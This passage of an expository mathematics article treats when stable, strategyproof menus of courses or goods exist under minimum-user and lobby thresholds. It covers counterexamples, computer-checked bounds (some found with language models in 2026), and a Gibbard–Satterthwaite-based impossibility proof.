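Even with two goods, monotonicity isn't enough if the menu can be empty. Suppose t = 4, u = 6, and five students have complete rankings. The department again uses the simple rule of running every course that at least t students rank first.

| Prefer course 1 (x1) | Prefer course 2 (x2) | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | {2} |
| 1 | 4 | {2} |
| 2 | 3 | empty |
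| 3 | 2 | empty |
| 4 | 1 | {1} |
| 5 | 0 | {1} |

The rule is anonymous, and it is monotone because losing a vote can't bring a course up to four votes. It is also stable. When one course runs, all five students take it, and at most one of them prefers the other. When neither runs, each course has a lobby of five, one fewer than u.

But the rule rewards the same lie as it did with ten students. When two students vote for course 1 and three for course 2, neither course runs, so a supporter of course 1 can get her second choice by voting for course 2. Monotonicity only prevents her switch from bringing in course 1, so it doesn't rule out this gain.

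The majority-based mechanism avoids this problem because it always runs something when there are at least t students. Fish and colleagues use this property in the last step of their proof.

A truthful rule can't avoid the problem in any other way, whatever the number of goods. If rankings are complete and a strategyproof mechanism returns the empty menu for one list of n ballots, it must return the empty menu for every list of n ballots. Suppose the menu is empty and one agent changes her ballot. If the new menu were non-empty, an agent whose original ballot was honest would have gained by lying, because she prefers any good to nothing. So the menu stays empty after each single change, and any list can be turned into any other by changing one ballot at a time.

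So whether a truthful mechanism offers anything may depend on the number of agents, but not on what they report. With five students, t = 4 and u = 6, never running a course would be anonymous and strategyproof, and it would be stable because no lobby could reach six. But it would be a poor rule, because it ignores the ballots. The majority-based mechanism offers the course that at least three of the five students prefer, and all five can take it.

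### When agents may leave goods out

Fish and colleagues prove their positive result only for complete rankings. Allowing truncated ones can make a truthful stable mechanism impossible even with two goods. Let t = u = 3 and take four students:

- Student 1: 1 ≻ 2
- Student 2: 2 ≻ 1
- Student 3: only 1
- Student 4: only 2

The four possible menus give:

| Menu | Users | Lobby for each missing course | Stable? |
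|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | course 1: 3; course 2: 3 | no |
| {1} | course 1: 3 | course 2: 2 | yes |
| {2} | course 2: 3 | course 1: 2 | yes |
| {1, 2} | course 1: 2; course 2: 2 | none | no |

A stable mechanism has to pick {1} or {2}. Suppose it picks {2}, so student 1 gets her second choice. If she instead reports "only 1", course 2 has only students 2 and 4 as users and is no longer feasible. Running both courses would still give each only two users, and running neither would leave course 1 with a lobby of three. Only {1} is stable, so the mechanism has to pick it, and student 1 gets her favourite.

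If the mechanism picks {1} instead, student 2 can likewise gain by reporting "only 2". This leaves course 1 with students 1 and 3, and the mechanism has to switch to {2}. Since one student can gain by lying whichever menu the mechanism picks, no stable mechanism is strategyproof here. The argument doesn't use anonymity, so this holds even for mechanisms that give some students more say than others.

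Neither lie changes anybody's first choice, so two students still rank course 1 first and two still rank course 2 first. The monotonicity condition for two goods concerns a vote moving from one good to the other, so it doesn't apply to a student who keeps her favourite and deletes the rest. The example also shows that a stable rule can't rely on first-choice counts when rankings may be truncated, because those counts are two and two both in a case where only {1} is stable and in another where only {2} is.

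Requiring complete rankings wouldn't make students willing to take a course they don't want. Suppose one student's true ranking is 1 ≻ 2, another wants only course 1, and two want only course 2. If they all have to list both courses, two students rank each course first and the tie-break gives {1}. The submitted rankings imply four users for course 1, but the two students who want only course 2 stay at home, leaving course 1 one student short of its minimum. The stable menu was {2}, which would have had three users.

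Allowing incomplete rankings makes a qualitative difference to truthful choice between two goods, at least when u = t. The example doesn't carry over directly to larger u. With t = 3 and u = 4, the same four honest ballots would also make the empty menu stable, so student 1 couldn't force the department to run course 1. Fish and colleagues say that allowing incomplete rankings doesn't seem to make "a qualitative jump" in their model, and they have few stronger results for complete rankings.

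A construction in their appendix helps to explain the difficulty. It turns truncated rankings of g goods into complete rankings of g + 1 by adding a good that stands for getting nothing. Each agent ranks the new good just below the last good she listed, with the goods she left out below it in any order, and u new agents rank it first. When u ≥ t, the new good is on every stable menu of the enlarged problem, and removing it gives the stable menus of the original one. In the example, good 3 is the new good, so "only 1" becomes 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2, and 1 ≻ 2 becomes 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3. Student 1's lie then swaps her second and third choices. Truncated ballots on two goods therefore have some of the complexity of three goods, where the guarantee fails even with complete rankings.

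### Counts that leave out too much

With five goods there are 120 complete rankings, so counting how many agents hold each one takes 120 numbers. A natural shorter summary records how many agents rank each good in each place, which takes 25. Many familiar rules need only these 25 counts. The Borda count, for example, gives each good points according to its place on each ballot and adds them up.

Fish and colleagues show that this summary can fail to determine even one stable menu. They construct two groups of 15 agents with five goods, t = 4 and u = 7. The rankings come in sets of five. Each set starts with one ranking, and each later ranking lowers every number in the previous one by one, with 1 becoming 5. For example, 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 is followed by 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 5.

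| Ranking and its four shifted versions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 2 agents each | 1 agent each |
| 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 1 agent each | none |
| 5 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 | none | 2 agents each |

In both groups, exactly three agents rank each good in each place, so all 25 numbers are the same. But the stable menus are completely different:

- Group A: {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 5}
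- Group B: {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}

A mechanism that uses only the 25 numbers has to return the same menu for both groups, and no menu is stable for both. The numbers don't even determine how many goods to offer, since group A needs two and group B needs three.

Checking one menu from each list shows what goes wrong:

| Menu | Group | Users | Lobbies | Stable for t = 4, u = 7? |
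|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | A | good 1: 6; good 3: 9 | good 2: 4; good 4: 6; good 5: 3 | yes |
| {1, 3} | B | good 1: 4; good 3: 11 | good 2: 5; good 4: 4; good 5: 7 | no, good 5's lobby is too large |
| {1, 2, 4} | A | good 1: 3; good 2: 6; good 4: 6 | good 3: 3; good 5: 3 | no, good 1 has too few users |
| {1, 2, 4} | B | good 1: 7; good 2: 4; good 4: 4 | good 3: 5; good 5: 3 | yes |

The lobby for good 5 consists of agents who rank it above both goods 1 and 3. We need whole ballots to find them, because knowing how many agents put good 5 second and how many put good 3 first doesn't tell us whether these are the same agents.

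Fish and colleagues use the same groups to show that a simple search for a stable menu can also lose this information. The search adds a good with a large enough lobby, removes one with too few users, and repeats. Starting from {1, 2}, it adds good 3, drops good 1, adds good 4, drops good 2, and so on through ten menus until it returns to {1, 2}. It goes through the same ten menus in both groups, so even the full record of the search isn't enough to tell which menus are stable.

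The definition of stability gives a summary that always identifies the stable menus. For each good j and each set S of other goods, record |j ≻ S|, the number of agents who prefer j to everything in S. These numbers include every count of users and every lobby. With five goods and complete rankings there are 75 of them, plus n itself, compared with 120 counts of whole rankings. With ten goods there are 5,110, compared with 3,628,800. But the mechanism must also choose among the stable menus so that no agent ever gains by reporting a false ranking, and with five goods each agent has 119 false rankings available.

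## When does a stable menu exist at all?

A mechanism can guarantee a stable menu only if one exists for every possible set of ballots. With two courses, the majority-based rule can guarantee one whenever u is at least t. With three courses, u has to be almost twice t.

### Nine students in a circle

Suppose a course needs four students, and nine students rank three courses:

- Three students: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3
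- Three students: 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1
- Three students: 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2

Six of the nine prefer course 1 to course 2, six prefer 2 to 3, and six prefer 3 to 1. The rankings are symmetric, so it is enough to check one menu of each size:

- **No courses.** All nine students lobby for each course.
- **One course, say {1}.** All nine students take it. Six of them prefer course 3 and three prefer course 2.
- **Two courses, say {1, 2}.** The students who like course 3 best choose course 1, which gives it six users. Course 2 has only three, one too few.
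- **All three courses.** Each has three users, so none can run.

The department can therefore run exactly one course, and whichever one it picks, six students will want a different one. The menus {1}, {2} and {3} are all stable if it takes seven students to force a course open, but no menu is stable if it takes six.

Fish and colleagues use this pattern to show that a stable menu isn't guaranteed to exist for any u up to 2t − 2. They give each of the three rankings to ⌈u/2⌉ students, which is at most t − 1. If the menu has two or three courses, some course has too few users, and if it has one or none, there is a lobby of at least u. The example still works with more courses if everyone ranks the extra ones below these three. An extra course has no users if any of the three is on the menu, and if none of them is, everyone lobbies for course 1.

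Song, Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Matching with Committee Preferences*, study a similar conflict in school admissions. Every admitted applicant must have enough support among the evaluators, no rejected applicant may have more than that level of support, and the school has a fixed number of places. Some sets of rankings make it impossible to meet all these conditions, so they look for a choice that nearly does. Fish and colleagues keep both conditions exact and ask how far apart t and u must be.

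They measure the distance by the ratio (u − 1)/(t − 1). The numerator is the largest lobby that the department can ignore, and the denominator is the largest group that can't keep a course open. In the example, the ratio is 5/3 when u = 6 and 2 when u = 7. A ratio of at least 1 means u ≥ t, and a ratio of at least 2 means u ≥ 2t − 1. (The ratio is undefined for t = 1, but then the department can run every course that somebody ranks first, and nobody lobbies for anything.)

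When the ratio is low, a stable menu may still exist, but it isn't guaranteed. The six students in the first example had two stable menus with t = u = 4, a ratio of 1.

### A large enough ratio always works

Fish and colleagues prove that with g goods, a ratio of at least g − 1 guarantees a stable menu. The department starts by offering every course that at least t students rank first.

Suppose at least one course is ranked first by t or more students, and let the menu consist of all such courses. Each course on the menu keeps the students who rank it first, so the menu is t-feasible. A student joins a lobby only if her first choice is missing. At most g − 1 courses are missing, and at most t − 1 students rank each one first, so no lobby has more than (g − 1)(t − 1) members. When the ratio is at least g − 1, this bound is at most u − 1.

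Now suppose no course has t first choices. If no course has u students who want it at all, the empty menu is stable. Otherwise the department picks a course that at least u students want and runs it alone. It has enough users because u ≥ t. The students who rank it first won't lobby against it, so each lobby again has at most (g − 1)(t − 1) members.

For two goods, this gives u ≥ t, even when students may leave courses out of their rankings. No smaller u is enough. If u is below t and exactly u students all prefer course 1 to course 2, they can force a course open but can't fill one.

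For three goods, the proof requires a ratio of 2, and the nine-student example shows that no lower ratio is enough. For four goods, the proof requires a ratio of 3, but the example rules out only ratios below 2.

### Adding and removing courses

Fish and colleagues settle the case of four goods by studying the add-and-remove search. The search adds a course only when every course on the menu has enough users, and when several courses qualify for a step, it takes the lowest-numbered one. If the search stops, it has found a stable menu, but it may cycle forever.

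Take t = 4, u = 7 and twelve students, three with each of these rankings: 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 4, 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 and 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2. Starting from the empty menu, the search adds course 1 and then never stops:

| Menu | Problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | nine students prefer course 2 | add 2 |
| {1, 2} | course 1 has three users | remove 1 |
| {2} | nine students prefer course 3 | add 3 |
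| {2, 3} | course 2 has three users | remove 2 |
| {3} | nine students prefer course 4 | add 4 |
| {3, 4} | course 3 has three users | remove 3 |
| {4} | nine students prefer course 1 | add 1 |
| {1, 4} | course 4 has three users | remove 4, back to {1} |

The search never reaches {1, 3} or {2, 4}, but both are stable. Under either menu, each course on it has six users and each missing course has a lobby of three.

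With four courses and u ≥ 2t − 1, every cycle yields a stable menu in this way. To prove this, we can assume that no course has t first choices. A course with t first choices will always have enough users, so the department can put all such courses on the menu and delete them, and everything ranked below them, from each ballot. Adding these courses to a stable menu for the shortened ballots gives a stable menu for the original ones.

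A cycle can't include the empty menu. To reach it, the search would have to remove a course that fewer than t students want at all, and such a course could never have had a lobby of u.

A cycle also cannot include three courses at once. If it did, the search would at some point have added a course j, with a lobby of at least u students, to a menu A of two or more courses. Later it would have removed j from another menu because j had fewer than t users. At least u − (t − 1) ≥ t of the lobbyists must then have preferred another course to j. They prefer j to everything in A, and there are only four courses, so the other course must be the one remaining course, k. If A already had three courses, there is no such k. Otherwise, k is the first choice of at least t students, which contradicts the simplification.

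Every cycle therefore alternates between one course and two. A cycle cannot involve only two courses, because the students who prefer the new course would have to number at least u to get it added, but fewer than t once it ran. Suppose the cycle goes through courses 1, 2 and 3. At least u students prefer 2 to 1, and each of them must also prefer 2 to 3 or 3 to 1. But the removals show that each of these two groups has at most t − 1 members. Together they have at most 2t − 2, which is less than u, so this cycle is impossible too.

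The only remaining case is a cycle through all four courses, numbered in the order the search adds them. At least u students prefer 3 to 2, and fewer than t prefer 1 to 2, so at least t students prefer 3 to 2 but do not prefer 1 to 2. These students prefer 3 to 1. By the same reasoning with course 4 in place of course 2, at least t students prefer 1 to 3, so {1, 3} is t-feasible. Fewer than t students prefer 2 to 3, and fewer than t prefer 4 to 1, so neither missing course has a large enough lobby. The menu {1, 3} is therefore stable, and so is {2, 4}.

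The method doesn't extend to five goods. The search goes through the same cycle for both groups of 15 agents described earlier, even though no menu is stable for both.

### Five and six goods by computer

For five and six goods, Fish and colleagues return to the lists of counts and the region of points at which each menu is stable. Each region is a polyhedron, a shape bounded by flat surfaces. A stable menu is guaranteed to exist exactly when these polyhedra together cover every point whose coordinates are nonnegative whole numbers.

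They tested this with z3, an open-source program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. They used it to search for a counterexample, meaning numbers t and u with u ≥ 2t − 1 and a list of counts for which every menu violates at least one of its g inequalities. The list has one count for each possible ranking, and because rankings can be truncated, there are 326 of them for five goods and 1,957 for six. The number of menus to rule out is 32 for five goods and 64 for six.

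For both numbers of goods, z3 reported that no counterexample exists. Because t and u were unknowns in the problem, this covers all thresholds and any number of agents. It completes the exact answers for small numbers of goods:

| Number of goods | A stable menu always exists exactly when |
|---|---|
| 2 | u ≥ t |
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 | u ≥ 2t − 1 |

This gives the thresholds for the department with six electives. If a course needs 11 students, the smallest u that guarantees a stable menu is 2 × 11 − 1 = 21.

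### Seven goods break the pattern

Yannai Gonczarowski and Sergiu Hart conjectured in 2020 that a ratio of 2 is enough for any number of goods. But when they and Sara Fish used z3 to check the conjecture for seven goods, they found a counterexample with 144 agents, t = 24 and u = 47.

They simplified it by hand to 70 agents, with t = 12 and u = 23. The goods lie on a circle, so that 1 follows 7, and ten agents rank each good first. The ten who start with good 1 have these rankings:

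| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 |
| 3 | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 5 |
| 1 | 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 5 |
| 1 | 1 ≻ 6 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 |

The other sixty have the same rankings shifted round the circle, so by symmetry only five menus of three goods and five menus of four need checking. Every menu of three is contestable because it leaves out a good with a lobby of at least 23, such as good 6 for {1, 2, 3}. Every menu of four is infeasible because it includes a good with at most 11 users, such as good 4 in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Smaller menus are therefore also contestable, and larger ones are also infeasible.

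The ratio here is exactly 2. With x copies of each agent, there is still no stable menu when t = 11x + 1 and u = 23x, and the ratio approaches 23/11, or about 2.09, as x grows. The conclusion also holds if the agents add the missing goods to the bottom of their rankings in any order.

In the other direction, Fish and colleagues lowered the sufficient ratio from g − 1 to g − 2 for four or more goods. They show that if u ≥ 2t − 1, either some single good is u-uncontestable as a menu or some pair of goods is t-feasible. Suppose neither is true. Then for every good there is another that at least u agents prefer to it. Moving from each good to the one preferred to it must eventually lead back to an earlier good. We can number the goods on this loop so that at least u agents prefer each good to the next, and at least u prefer the last good to the first.

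No pair is feasible, so fewer than t agents prefer 3 to 2. At least u − (t − 1) ≥ t agents therefore prefer 1 to 3. Repeating this step along the loop shows that at least t agents prefer 1 to the last good. But at least u prefer the last good to 1, so these two goods form a feasible pair, which is a contradiction.

This is enough to find a stable menu when no good has t first choices. An uncontestable single good is stable if at least t agents want it, and we can start by dropping the goods that fewer than t agents want. If there is a feasible pair instead, only agents whose first choice is one of the other g − 2 goods can join its lobbies, so each lobby has at most (g − 2)(t − 1) members.

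### The 2026 bounds

In May 2026 Fish used language models to improve both bounds. For the necessary ratio, one model searched for sets of ballots without a stable menu, another wrote instructions for the next attempt, and a script checked whether the proposed ballots had a stable menu. The fifth attempt, about six hours after the start, produced an example with 27 agents and nine goods that has no stable menu for t = 4 and u = 8. Making x copies of each agent gives t = 3x + 1 and u = 8x, so the ratio approaches 8/3, or about 2.67, as x grows. In earlier constructions, every menu of some size k was contestable and every menu of size k + 1 was infeasible. Fish and colleagues had asked whether this must always be so, and the new example shows that it need not be.

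The new sufficient ratio is about g/2 + log₂(g + 1). ChatGPT-5.5 Pro produced it from a single request in about half an hour. A script that checks one set of ballots can't confirm that the ratio is sufficient for every set, but a bound of this size has a short proof.

Assume again that no good has t first choices, so at most g(t − 1) agents want anything. When the goods are compared two at a time by majority, some good beats or ties with at least half of the others. Put it on the menu, set aside the goods it beats or ties with, and repeat with the rest. Each round at least halves the number of goods remaining, so at most log₂(g + 1) goods go on the menu. Every good left off loses to or ties with one on the menu, so its lobby contains at most half of the agents who want anything, which is at most g(t − 1)/2. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved a similar result for committees, which *Winning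 in the Limit* (2026) states as ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 members for m candidates.

Some goods on this menu may have fewer than t users. We remove such goods one at a time until every remaining good has at least t users. Each removal displaces at most t − 1 agents, so it adds at most t − 1 members to any lobby. There are at most log₂(g + 1) removals, so no lobby ends up with more than (t − 1)(g/2 + log₂(g + 1)) members. This bound is less than u if the ratio is at least g/2 + log₂(g + 1).

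The new bound is lower than the old bound of g − 2 when g/2 − 2 is greater than log₂(g + 1). This is true from 12 goods on, where the two values are 4 and 3.70. With 11 goods, they are 3.5 and 3.58, so the old bound is slightly better.

A different choice of starting menu does better still when there are many goods. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) presents a theorem by Song, Nguyen and Lin about committees of at most k members. They prove that some such committee always keeps every lobby down to a fraction

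c(k) = 1 − (k − 1)/k^(k/(k−1))

of the voters. For five members this is about 0.465. The theorem doesn't require that anybody use the committee's members, but the removal step takes care of that. Starting from such a committee, the same argument guarantees a stable menu whenever the ratio is at least c(k)·g + k, for any choice of k. This follows from combining the two arguments; it isn't a theorem in either paper. The last column gives its value for the best k.

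| Goods | g − 2 | g/2 + log₂(g + 1) | c(k)·g + k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 11 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 18 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 98 | 56.7 | 38.1 |
| 600 | 598 | 309.2 | 106.9 |

As k grows, c(k) shrinks towards zero, so the ratio needed for a guarantee grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of g. The constructions without a stable menu reach a ratio of only 8/3, however many goods there are. One of the language models produced a flawed proof that the necessary ratio must keep growing with g. It therefore remains open whether some constant ratio is enough for any number of goods.

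Fish and colleagues consider a large university with 600 electives, each of which needs 11 students. The g − 2 bound guarantees a stable menu only if it takes 5,981 students to force a course open. The bound from the language model lowers this to about 3,100, and the committee theorem lowers it to about 1,070. But if the electives belong to 100 departments with six each, and students like the electives in their own department best, each department can choose its menu separately and a lobby threshold of 21 is enough.

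## Why does the guarantee fail with three or more goods?

With two courses, a student whose favourite doesn't run takes the other one whatever she reports. With three, she still cares which of the other two runs, and she may be able to help her second choice by ranking it first. Fish and colleagues prove that for three to six goods, no anonymous mechanism that always picks a stable menu can rule this out, so none is strategyproof. They prove this by choosing a group size at which a stable menu must contain exactly one course, and applying a well-known theorem about single-winner elections.

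### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if at least three options can win under a strategyproof voting rule, the rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among those options always wins. The result applies to rules that pick exactly one winner, without using chance, for every possible list of strict rankings.

The theorem does not cover votes between two options, where majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. A voter who prefers a to b can lie only by supporting b, which cannot help her. With a third option, she can also abandon a favourite that has no chance for a second choice that does. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) gives a stylised version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which 49 per cent of voters rank Bush first, 40 per cent Gore and 11 per cent Nader. The Nader voters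 all prefer Gore to Bush, so as a group they would have gained by ranking Gore first.

### The proof for groups of 2t − 1

Suppose a course needs at least t students, where t ≥ 2, and let the lobby threshold be u = 2t − 1, the lowest that guarantees a stable menu for three to six goods. Take a group of exactly 2t − 1 students with complete rankings and a department that uses an anonymous stable mechanism.

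1. **The department must run something.** If it ran nothing, all 2t − 1 students would lobby for each course, which is enough to force one open.
2. **It can't run two courses or more.** Two courses would need 2t users, one more than there are students. So the department always runs exactly one course, and the mechanism is a voting rule with a single winner.
3. **Every course can win.** If all the students rank course j first, the department has to run j, because otherwise they would all lobby for it. At least three courses can therefore win.
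4. **No student is a dictator.** Suppose student 1 were a dictator, and she and student 2 had different favourites. If they exchanged ballots, the winner would change, but anonymity requires it to stay the same.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the mechanism isn't strategyproof. For some set of ballots, at least one student can gain by lying.

The fourth step works only if t is at least 2. When t = 1, the group has a single student, who is a dictator under any sensible rule even though nobody is treated unequally.

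Fish and colleagues state the theorem only for up to six goods because their mechanisms must work for groups of every size, and with seven or more goods some larger groups have no stable menu when u = 2t − 1. But a group of 2t − 1 students always has one. Any course that runs alone has 2t − 1 users, which is at least t, and a rival's lobby reaches 2t − 1 only if every student prefers the rival. So {j} is stable exactly when there is no other course that everyone prefers to j. Any student's favourite meets this condition, however many courses there are, and the four steps work for any g ≥ 3.

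The department could therefore satisfy stability and strategyproofness by always running student 1's favourite course. It can't satisfy both and also treat the students alike unless it uses chance. For example, it could draw one ballot at random and run the course at the top. Every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, a student whose ballot is drawn can only lose by having lied, and the resulting menu is always stable in a group of this size. Endriss notes that random rules fall outside the theorem for this reason.

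### Three students and three courses

The smallest case has t = 2, u = 3 and three students:

- Student 1: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3
- Student 2: 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1
- Student 3: 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1

Suppose the department runs the course with the most first choices and breaks ties in favour of the lowest number. Each course is one student's first choice, so course 1 runs. This outcome is stable, since only students 2 and 3 would rather have another course and a lobby needs three students. But student 3 likes course 1 least. If she reports 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1, course 2 gets two first choices and runs instead, so she gets her true second choice.

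The department could try to fix this by running the course that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, or course 1 if none does. On the ballots above, this rule picks course 2. But suppose student 3's true ranking is 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2. Then majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so course 1 runs by default. Student 2, who likes course 1 least, can report 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 instead. Course 3 then beats both others, and she gets her second choice.

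The theorem implies that every other anonymous stable rule fails too, and with three students we can check this directly using two facts. First, a course can't run if all three students prefer the same other course to it. Second, by the Muller–Satterthwaite condition, the winner under a strategyproof rule must still win after ballots change, as long as no other course overtakes it on any ballot.

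Start with the ballots in row A, where the majorities run in a circle. The three courses have symmetric positions, so we can number them so that course 1 wins. The other rows follow:

| Row | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 | 1 | by the choice of numbering |
| B | 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 | 1 | nothing has overtaken 1 since row A |
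| C | 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 1 | everyone prefers 3 to 2, and if 3 won, it would also win in row B |
| D | 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 1 | nothing has overtaken 1 since row C |
| E | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 | 2 | everyone prefers 2 to 1, and if 3 won, it would also win in row C |
| F | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 3 | everyone prefers 3 to 1, and if 2 won, it would also win in row D |

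Student 1's favourite wins in every row, even when the other two students agree on something else. A dictatorship of student 1 is consistent with the whole table, but no anonymous rule is. Suppose one student reports 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 and two report 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1. If student 1 ranks course 2 first, we can reach these ballots from row E without any course overtaking course 2, so course 2 must win. If student 3 ranks course 2 first, we can reach them from row F without any course overtaking course 3, so course 3 must win. The two cases differ only in who cast which ballot, so an anonymous rule would have to choose the same winner in both.

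### Why monotonicity no longer protects voters

The two-good proof works for a group of any size, but it breaks down with three goods, as the following example shows. Let t = 3 and u = 5, and suppose that three students rank course 1 first, two rank course 2 first and one ranks course 3 first. The department runs every course with at least three first choices, so it runs only course 1. The student who ranks course 3 first truly ranks the courses 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1. If she names course 2 first instead, courses 1 and 2 each have three first choices, so both run and she takes course 2.

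The change is monotone, since she moved her vote to course 2 and only course 2 came onto the menu. With two courses, monotonicity was enough because her false vote always went to the course she was already taking. With three, it can go to a course she wants and doesn't yet have.

The menu {1, 2} was also stable on her honest ballot, because she would use course 2 and both courses would have three users. The department could have noticed this only by looking at second choices. If her ranking were 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, course 2 would have only two users and couldn't run. But when a mechanism uses second choices, students may lie about those too.

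A different property would be enough to prevent these lies, namely that a student whose favourite isn't on the menu can't add anything to it. Students whose favourite is on the menu already have nothing to gain from lying.

### Larger groups and larger lobbies

The proof covers only groups of 2t − 1 students with u = 2t − 1. Fish and colleagues point out that truthful mechanisms might still exist for larger groups or a higher u, and leave these cases to future research. The proof does not extend to a higher u because it needs a group size at which stability always requires exactly one course. If u is 2t or more, no such size exists. A group smaller than u may be offered nothing, because it is too small to form a lobby, and a group of at least u students may be able to fill two courses.

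A suitable rule is easy to find when there are fewer than u students. If there are at least t, the department can hold a majority vote between courses 1 and 2 and never run any others. Everyone takes the winner, no lobby can reach u members, and nobody can gain by lying in a vote between two options. This is not a good rule for a student who wants course 3, but it is anonymous, stable and strategyproof.

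With five students instead of three, and again three courses, t = 2 and u = 3, the department can always choose a stable menu by looking only at first choices. If at least three students rank a course first, the department runs that course alone. Otherwise, two courses have two first choices each, and the department runs both. A course that runs alone has five users, and at most two students would rather have something else. When two courses run, only one student misses her favourite.

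The rule is also truthful. If a course runs alone, a student who wants a different course can't take away any of its three votes. If two courses run, the student who wants the third is its only supporter, and voting for something else won't make it run. Two extra students are enough to make truthful voting possible.

This rule is a special case of one that works for any number of courses. Neither the rule nor the argument for it appears in Fish and colleagues' paper, but the proof is short. For a set D of courses, let F(D) be the number of students whose first choice is in D. The department drops every course that belongs to at least one set D with

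F(D) ≤ 2^(|D| − 1) · (t − 1),

where |D| is the number of courses in D, and runs the rest. So it drops a single course with at most t − 1 first choices, a pair with at most 2(t − 1) between them, three courses with at most 4(t − 1), and so on.

The limit doubles with each extra course so that small sets can be combined. Suppose that two sets are each within their limits and neither contains the other. Together they have at most twice as many first choices as the larger limit allows, and their union has at least one more course than either of them, so the union is within its limit as well. All the dropped courses together therefore form a set D* that is within its limit. Three things follow:

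- Every course that runs has at least t first choices, because otherwise the department would have dropped it.
- Only students whose first choice is in D* can join a lobby. If at least one course runs, D* contains at most g − 1 courses, so no lobby has more than 2^(g−2) · (t − 1) members.
- If a student's favourite is in D*, no false ballot of hers can increase F(D*). The department still drops everything in D*, and perhaps more, so she can't add a course to the menu.

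Monotonicity did not guarantee the last point. This rule does, so it is strategyproof. It is also stable when u is at least 2^(g−2) · (t − 1) + 1 and there are more than 2^(g−1) · (t − 1) students. With fewer students it would drop every course, but if there are also fewer than u students, the department can use the majority vote between courses 1 and 2.

With t = 11, as in the department with six electives, the rule needs these numbers:

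| Courses | Lowest u that guarantees a stable menu | Lowest u for this truthful rule | Fewest students for this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| 5 | 21 | 81 | 161 |
| 6 | 21 | 161 | 321 |

For three courses, the department doesn't have to raise u if it has at least 41 students. For six, it would have to ignore lobbies of up to 160 students, which few departments would be willing to do. The doubling makes the proof easy, but a different rule might work with a lower u.

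With four or more courses, however, u = 2t − 1 isn't enough even in very large groups. Suppose that in a group of at least 4t − 2 students, 2t − 1 rank course 1 last and all the others, who also number at least 2t − 1, rank it first. Course 1 has to run because it has enough supporters to force it open. The students who rank it last can fill at most one other course, and they need one, because if course 1 ran alone they would all lobby for something else. So exactly one other course runs alongside course 1, and these 2t − 1 students effectively choose it.

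At least three courses remain, and if the 2t − 1 students agree on a favourite among them, that course has to run. The proof for small groups therefore applies again, so one of these students can sometimes gain by lying. If there were only three courses in total, the same construction would leave two, and a majority vote could decide between them.

For three courses, these arguments don't cover groups of between 2t and 4t − 4 students that are large enough to form a lobby. For four or more, they don't show whether a truthful rule exists when u is in a certain range above 2t − 1. Fish's sequel from June 2026 doesn't address truthfulness.

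Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to restrict the rankings that students may hold, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that every ranking is possible. For example, the goods might lie along a line, with each student preferring the ones closest to her.

### Rules with several winners

When two courses can run together, one might turn to a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for several winners. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) proves the best-known one. Endriss states it for two kinds of voter. An *optimist* judges a set of winners by the one she likes best, and a *pessimist* by the one she likes least. Suppose there are at least three options and each can be the only winner. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the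 winners.

A student with unit demand is an optimist, so strategyproofness ensures only that optimists can't gain by misreporting. The theorem also needs this to hold for pessimists, and it can fail. Under the five-student rule, say courses 1 and 2 have two first choices each and the fifth student's ranking is 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1. If she votes truthfully, the department runs courses 1 and 2. If she votes for course 2 instead, it has three first choices and runs alone. A pessimist gains from this because the worst course offered is now 2 instead of 1. A student with unit demand doesn't gain, because she takes course 2 in both cases.

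The five-student rule is therefore truthful for optimists, allows each course to win alone, and doesn't guarantee any student her favourite. A pessimist can manipulate it, so it doesn't contradict the Duggan–Schwartz theorem.

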